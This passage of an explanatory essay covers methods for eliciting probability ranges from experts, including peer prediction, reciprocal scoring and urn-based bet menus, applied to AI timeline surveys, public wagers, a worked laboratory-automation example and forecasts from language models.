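| a random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

(Errors are relative to the average of the group without an incentive, and lower is better.) For best guesses, paying on the proxy worked as well as paying on the truth (p = 0.40). It worked slightly worse for full distributions (p = 0.03), where people also had to state their uncertainty, but both worked clearly better than no incentive. Lehmann notes, however, that these people were predicting a panel much more skilled than themselves. They had good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth, so the result may not carry over to equals predicting one another.

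Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's forecasts of American deaths from COVID-19. In August 2020, their median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams ranked 13 policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83), which Karger and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But both teams could have made the same mistakes about the policies, as they evidently did about the number of deaths.

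Tests of the other families are weaker. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people who played a simple peer-prediction game many times soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee. The game was easy to manipulate and honesty took no effort, both of which favoured the flat fee. Two studies of self-resolving markets found them about as accurate as ordinary markets or slightly worse. In one, many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed. In the other, even the ordinary market did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

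Most supposed tests of the Bayesian truth serum only told people that honesty would pay, without explaining why. That alone often made answers more honest, at least where people were inclined to flatter themselves. In one study, 81% of students said they would vote to donate to a public good when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% did so when it was real. Telling students that truthful answers would earn more lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%. When researchers used the serum to score forecasts of long-term energy prices, the results made little sense. Experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, scored well, while those who forecast a rise between those ranges lost points.

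### Effort and conformity

The main argument for paying on proxies is that it encourages effort, since even an honest expert may not bother to think without an incentive. In an experiment reported in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024), people guessed which of two boxes marbles were being drawn from, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see more draws. Those paid according to other people's answers did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those paid for being right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock similarly argue for reciprocal scoring on questions about human extinction because no ordinary score can reward good work on them. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* puts the argument, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is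 the natural one to agree on.

The objection to paying people for matching each other's answers is that they may settle on whatever everybody already thinks. Lehmann's example is two people who earn money if they give a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. In a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, though they said the differences were small.

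A proxy probably helps if the evidence is public and the experts would otherwise answer carelessly. But if the experimenter is consulting a few people because they know things that others don't, paying them to match other people's answers discourages them from sharing that knowledge. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these mechanisms yet. Another reason for caution with ranges is that their usual width can become a matter of convention. If most experts in a field give ranges ten points wide, someone with good grounds for a range of forty points would lose money by reporting it.

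## Eliciting probability ranges for AI timelines

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some capability. Thousands of people have given timelines, nearly always as single numbers. No published study appears to have used an incentive-compatible method to elicit probability ranges for them, so anyone who wants such ranges has to combine existing surveys, public wagers and the laboratory methods.

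### What surveys ask now

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. But only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs.

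The question format also affected the answers. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts (2017) had already found this pattern among both AI experts and online workers, but does not know which format gives more reliable answers.

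An expert with a single probability distribution would read both kinds of answer off the same curve, so the format should not matter to her. If she has a band of curves instead, neither question has a single answer, and the format may influence which one she gives. The effect of format therefore suggests that many of the researchers were not reporting a number they had already worked out. It doesn't prove that they had bands in mind, since some may have taken "10, 20 and 50 years" as a hint about when to expect the milestone.

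The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more detailed survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three rounds, with 339 experts. The experts gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles for many quantities. The paper attributes 49% of the total variation in these forecasts to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

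Neither figure measures imprecision, since the "within" part is only the spread of outcomes in each expert's distribution. For yes-or-no questions, the panel collected only one number from each expert. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. These answers don't show whether an expert who said 60% would have rejected 45%.

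Another LEAP question is whether the average panelist will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. This uses panelists' opinions as a proxy for actual progress, and readers can easily mistake a forecast of what people will say for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had described the results, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

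In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. But this is still one distribution, which gives an exact probability to every year.

### The November 2026 forecasts

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

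That last figure looks like a probability range, but it could be the spread of several authors' single estimates. A reader deciding how far to trust the forecast would want to know which.

The post's forecasts are a good starting point for a set of priors. One simple extrapolation puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, and another, based on how much staff say AI speeds up their work, puts it in mid-2028. The Project's main model gives a median of February 2027 once fitted to the latest evidence. A forecaster who finds all of these methods reasonable and has no grounds for weighting them has several distributions instead of one.

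The main evidence is a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have even less reason to settle on one figure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the same report, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

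Signs of imprecision within one person are harder to find, because few surveys include questions about it. One example is in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where a forecaster compared their own medians with those of the Project's members, then withdrew the comparison after looking more closely, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### What public wagers reveal

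People already bet on AI with their own money. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes a bet in which Vasco Grilo pays Manheim $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and Manheim pays Grilo $1,000 if it does not. If both men care only about the money, Manheim thinks the probability of unemployment averaging above 8% is more than one third, and Grilo thinks it is less.

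A wager like this is a single row of a bet menu. An expert whose probability range for high unemployment is 20% to 60% would refuse both sides under the unanimity rule, so the record of public bets leaves out many of the least certain people. The wager's outcome is also only loosely tied to AI progress. One commenter would have taken Grilo's side because AI companies could automate remote work without pushing unemployment above 8% so soon. Manheim could also win because of an ordinary recession.

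The writer Freddie deBoer tried to avoid such problems by attaching 17 conditions to a bet. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He chose economic statistics because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*), whereas people can keep redefining terms like AGI (artificial general intelligence). DeBoer wins only if all the conditions hold. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and output must be between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026.

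Most of the limits are very generous, but the requirement that no occupational category lose half of its jobs drew objections. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would take deBoer's side on everything else, but points out that some categories are small enough for this to happen quite easily. The official statistics sort jobs into 23 major groups and many smaller ones, so the result could depend on which groups count as categories.

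Traders on the prediction site Manifold agreed that this was a weak point. In *Will the US economy still be normal*, they gave it a 71% chance of holding, compared with 78% to 86% for four of the other conditions. If these five conditions were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 34%. Yet in another market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, traders put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61%. Either traders expect the conditions to fail together, or the two markets are inconsistent. In either case, someone's answer to the combined question would be weak evidence of what they expect from AI.

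Questions about capabilities are more relevant but harder to settle. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* do it within a year if it chose to, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply its own criteria for the prediction before giving it a probability of about 6%.

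### A worked exercise

An experimenter could apply the urn method to the laboratory milestone on terms like these:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system runs a chemistry laboratory for 30 days in a row. People may deliver supplies and remove waste, but may not touch the equipment or choose the experiments. |
| Test | The judge sets 20 research questions at the start. A second laboratory repeats the work, and at least 16 of the answers must hold up. |
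| Dates | The end of 2028, 2031 and 2035 |
| Judge | The director of a national standards institute, or a named deputy. Neither may own shares in AI or automation companies. |
| Ruling | By 31 March after each date: "passed", "not passed" or "unsettled". The judge must hold an open trial every year and cover the entrants' costs. |
| Called-off terms | If the ruling is "unsettled", all bets on that date are void, including the urn bets. |
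| Payment | $1,000 for a winning bet, adjusted for inflation, on 30 June after the ruling. The money is in escrow from the start. |

The event is a public demonstration, so a capable system that a company keeps secret does not count. This makes the question easier to settle but a little less interesting. The questions for 2028 and 2031 pay out in 2029 and 2032, because a prize in 2029 is a better incentive than the same prize in 2036.

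The expert goes through the urn procedure separately for each date, and a sealed envelope determines which date and which choice will count. She also chooses between each of a list of lotteries and a bet that the judge will reach a ruling, which shows how likely she thinks a ruling is. She then lists any shares she owns in companies that would gain or lose from the milestone.

Suppose her range for the end of 2031 is 10% to 42% and her α is 0.75. A bet on the milestone is worth 0.18 to her and a bet against it 0.66. The experimenter first offers an urn with at least 5 red and 45 blue balls. A bet on red is worth 0.175 to her and a bet on blue 0.575, so she prefers the milestone bet both times. The next urn has at least 20 red and 65 blue balls. Red is now worth about 0.24 and blue about 0.69, so she prefers the urn both times. These four choices place the lower end of her range between 5%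 and 20% and the upper end between 35% and 55%. If the search ends with a form that shows 12% to 45%, she can correct the range on the slider. Her first pass through the two lists changes it to 9% to 42%, and her second to 10% to 42%.

After she has done the same for the other two dates, the experimenter has three points on each edge of her band:

| Milestone by the end of | Lower probability | Upper probability |
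|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 20% |
| 2031 | 10% | 42% |
| 2035 | 20% | 60% |

She sees the band on a graph and can still revise it. The graph also shows how she might have answered an ordinary survey. Asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, she could have given any year from 2033, when the upper edge of the band crosses 50%, to the year when the lower edge does, which is after 2035. Asked for the chance by 2035, she could have said anything from 20% to 60%, so she could appear optimistic in one survey and sceptical in another without changing her view.

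The exercise is feasible for a small panel. The interviews in Paris took about an hour, and LEAP's experts already spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. LEAP asked its panel for forecasts of AGI timelines again in 2026, in the round covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A few dozen panel members could go through the urn procedure for one or two questions, and everyone else could just state a range.

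### How the band could shift

The terms above remove some distortions but not all. Even with an open trial, critics could claim that a technician secretly helped. Suppose the expert thinks that one in five genuine successes would end in a dispute the judge cannot resolve, whereas failures are always clear. She may also expect money to be worth half as much to her in a world where machines can run laboratories. Or she may own shares that would triple her wealth if the milestone occurred, so that an extra dollar would be worth only a third as much to her. If she answers every question honestly, the urn method returns these ranges:

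| What affects the value of her bets | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4% to 20% | 10% to 42% | 20% to 60% |
| one success in five stays unsettled | 3% to 17% | 8% to 37% | 17% to 55% |
| money is worth half as much after a success | 2% to 11% | 4% to 27% | 10% to 43% |
| her shares triple her wealth after a success | 1% to 8% | 3% to 20% | 6% to 34% |
| all three | under 1% to 3% | 1% to 9% | 1% to 18% |

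All three distortions lower the measured range, and together they lower it so much that for 2035 it does not overlap with her true range. She thinks the chance is at least 20%, but the experimenter would report that she thinks it is at most 18%. The measured range is also less than half as wide as the true one, so she would look both sceptical and fairly sure of herself.

These problems are especially likely with AI experts, since many own shares in the companies they study and some expect money to become less important. The experimenter can choose experts who own no such shares, or at least report results separately for those who do and those who don't. There is no similar remedy for experts' views about the future value of money, but those views should affect a bet that pays in 2029 less than one that pays in 2036. Disputes should be rare because the trial is open.

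### Experts who care about the decision

An expert's forecast may influence a decision she cares about. Suppose a government pays her $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty) and will pause AI development if she puts the milestone's probability at 50% or more. If her true probability is 40%, reporting 50% costs her $1,000 × 0.1² = $10 on average. She will exaggerate if a pause is worth more than $10 to her.

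A larger payment makes lying more expensive for the expert, but Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that no payment scheme that asks only for her belief can solve the problem completely. The theorem assumes that the government does not know how much she cares about its decision. If her stake in the decision could take at least two values, however close together, and she might hold any belief with either stake, then no incentive-compatible scheme can let the decision depend on her report.

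To see why, let x(p) be the chance of a pause after an honest report of p, and compare two experts who share the same belief but value a pause differently, at θ₁ and θ₂. If both report honestly, they expect the same payment, so their total payoffs differ by (θ₁ − θ₂) × x(p). If honesty is best for both, then as the belief changes slightly, each expert's payoff changes at a rate equal to the payment she would get if the event occurred minus the payment she would get if it did not. That rate is the same for both experts, so the gap between their payoffs stays constant as p changes. Therefore x(p) must also be constant, which means the government is ignoring the forecast.

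Cowgill proposes asking the expert about her stake as well as her belief. The decision can then respond to both, although the scheme may have to pay her something extra. In these contracts, reporting a higher stake never makes an expert less likely to get the decision she wants, and her payments adjust accordingly. That may be acceptable between a company and one of its managers, which is Cowgill's example, but a government could hardly sell its advisers influence over a pause. The theory also assumes that the decision does not affect the event, whereas the purpose of a pause would be to delay the milestone.

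The problem arises for AI timelines because many forecasters have strong views about policy. Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post as their forecast. They may well have settled on the forecast before the policy, but paying for accuracy could not guarantee that. Spreading the influence over many experts reduces the temptation to exaggerate. If a ten-point exaggeration raises the chance of a pause by only one percentage point, the $10 penalty deters anyone who values the pause at less than $1,000.

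### Ranges or single numbers

Some critics think experts should not give governments numbers on the largest questions. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deriving the figure from a reliable theory, or appealing to her own judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so only judgement is left. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a better reason than a forecaster's judgement.

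A range would not satisfy this objection, because an expert who says "1% to 30%" has no more past cases to count than one who says "10%", although she is more open about it. The objection is limited in scope. The essay accepts quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP and values its work. A milestone such as the unaided laboratory has at least some relevant history in earlier attempts at automation.

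Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would still ask experts for numbers, but for more than one per question. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a *Belief* of 1/6 in a star, because one side certainly has one. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly do not. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

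Lohn's die is in effect a partly known urn, for which Belief and Plausibility equal the lower and upper probability. They can differ from these probabilities when an analyst combines conflicting testimony, so Lohn warns against always treating them as bounds on a probability. He advises asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they leave to ignorance, with the three shares adding up to 1. A probability of 25% fits an expert who gives shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, but it fits equally well an expert who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 and so claims to know almost nothing. Lohn's questions are much easier to put to people than a menu of bets, but they give experts no incentive to answer honestly.

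One can argue for ranges without rejecting numbers. A forecaster may have good reason to think that 2060 is too late for her median date but no reason to prefer 2036 to 2040. If she picks one anyway, readers will take the choice as information. The recent record supports some modesty of this kind. Less than three months before METR's report, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based distribution gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the Project now infers for November 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the Project concluded that its model had probably been wrong, a possibility that no single run of the model could represent.

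Advocates of single numbers reply that forecasters learn by finding out how wrong they were. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity, including from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. No strictly proper, continuous score would have allowed the same comparison for ranges. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples, from the summer of 2026, is a forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. We can see this bias because the forecasters gave single numbers. If they had said "1% to 50%", it would be hard to say whether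 they had been wrong.

Single distributions are also easier to plan with. Ord uses a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made before the November update to calculate the chance of transformative AI in each American presidential term. The chance is 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that, with 24% left for later terms. A planner can divide a budget in roughly these proportions. With a range for each term, she would first need a rule for weighing the best and worst cases. Supporters of ranges would answer that she needs such a rule anyway, and that using a single distribution only hides the choice from her.

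Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement about timelines, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than optimise around any one estimate. A probability range suits this use. If an expert's upper probability for 2028 is 20%, a government should prepare for that scenario even if her lower probability is only 4%.

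The two sides want forecasts for different purposes, and a survey can serve both by asking for a number first and then a range. The number is more useful for questions that will be settled within a few years, because it can be scored. The range is more informative for a milestone in 2035, since there is little evidence and the forecast can't be scored for a decade. Replacing all the numbers with ranges would leave nothing in the record that anyone could check.

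### Ranges from language models

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers have begun to ask them for ranges. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to give the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one for each possible answer to a question. A program checks that the lower probabilities add up to no more than 1, and repeats the prompt until they do.

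Yang and colleagues tested the method on puzzles that required a model to work out a rule from examples, such as the shift of one letter that turns APPLE into BQQMF. As the model saw more examples, it made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, but its ordinary statements of confidence hardly changed. The ranges given by the students in Paris similarly narrowed as they saw more chips. Yang and colleagues also switched some letters to lower case at random, so that more than one answer was acceptable. The ranges rightly did not widen, since more examples cannot remove that kind of uncertainty.

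Another of their prompts has the model give the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if a given answer is correct. It does this for each answer, and the prices must add up to exactly $1. This rules out a range, because a cautious buyer with a range of 20% to 60% would pay 20 cents for a bet on the event and 40 cents for a bet against it, a total of only 60 cents. Yang and colleagues therefore use the prices only to obtain single probabilities. A third method is to put the same question to several models, or several times to one model, and take the lowest and highest answers as the range. With different models, this range measures disagreement among them, much as the spread of answers does in a survey of experts.

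The model cannot win a prize from any of these bets, so its answers are closer to the ranges that people state without payment than to those inferred from their choices. Good results on puzzles also do not guarantee good ranges for distant events. According to Alexander, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they too have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

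Some experiments are much easier to run with models than with people. An experimenter could give a model the same urn menu hundreds of times, varying the wording and order, and see how much its range changes. Nobody has yet given the same person the menu even twice. The experimenter could also show the model half of the evidence on laboratory automation, then all of it, and check whether the range narrows. But there is no evidence yet on whether a model's choices between urns and events follow any consistent attitude to ambiguity. If they don't, the range inferred from them has no clear meaning.
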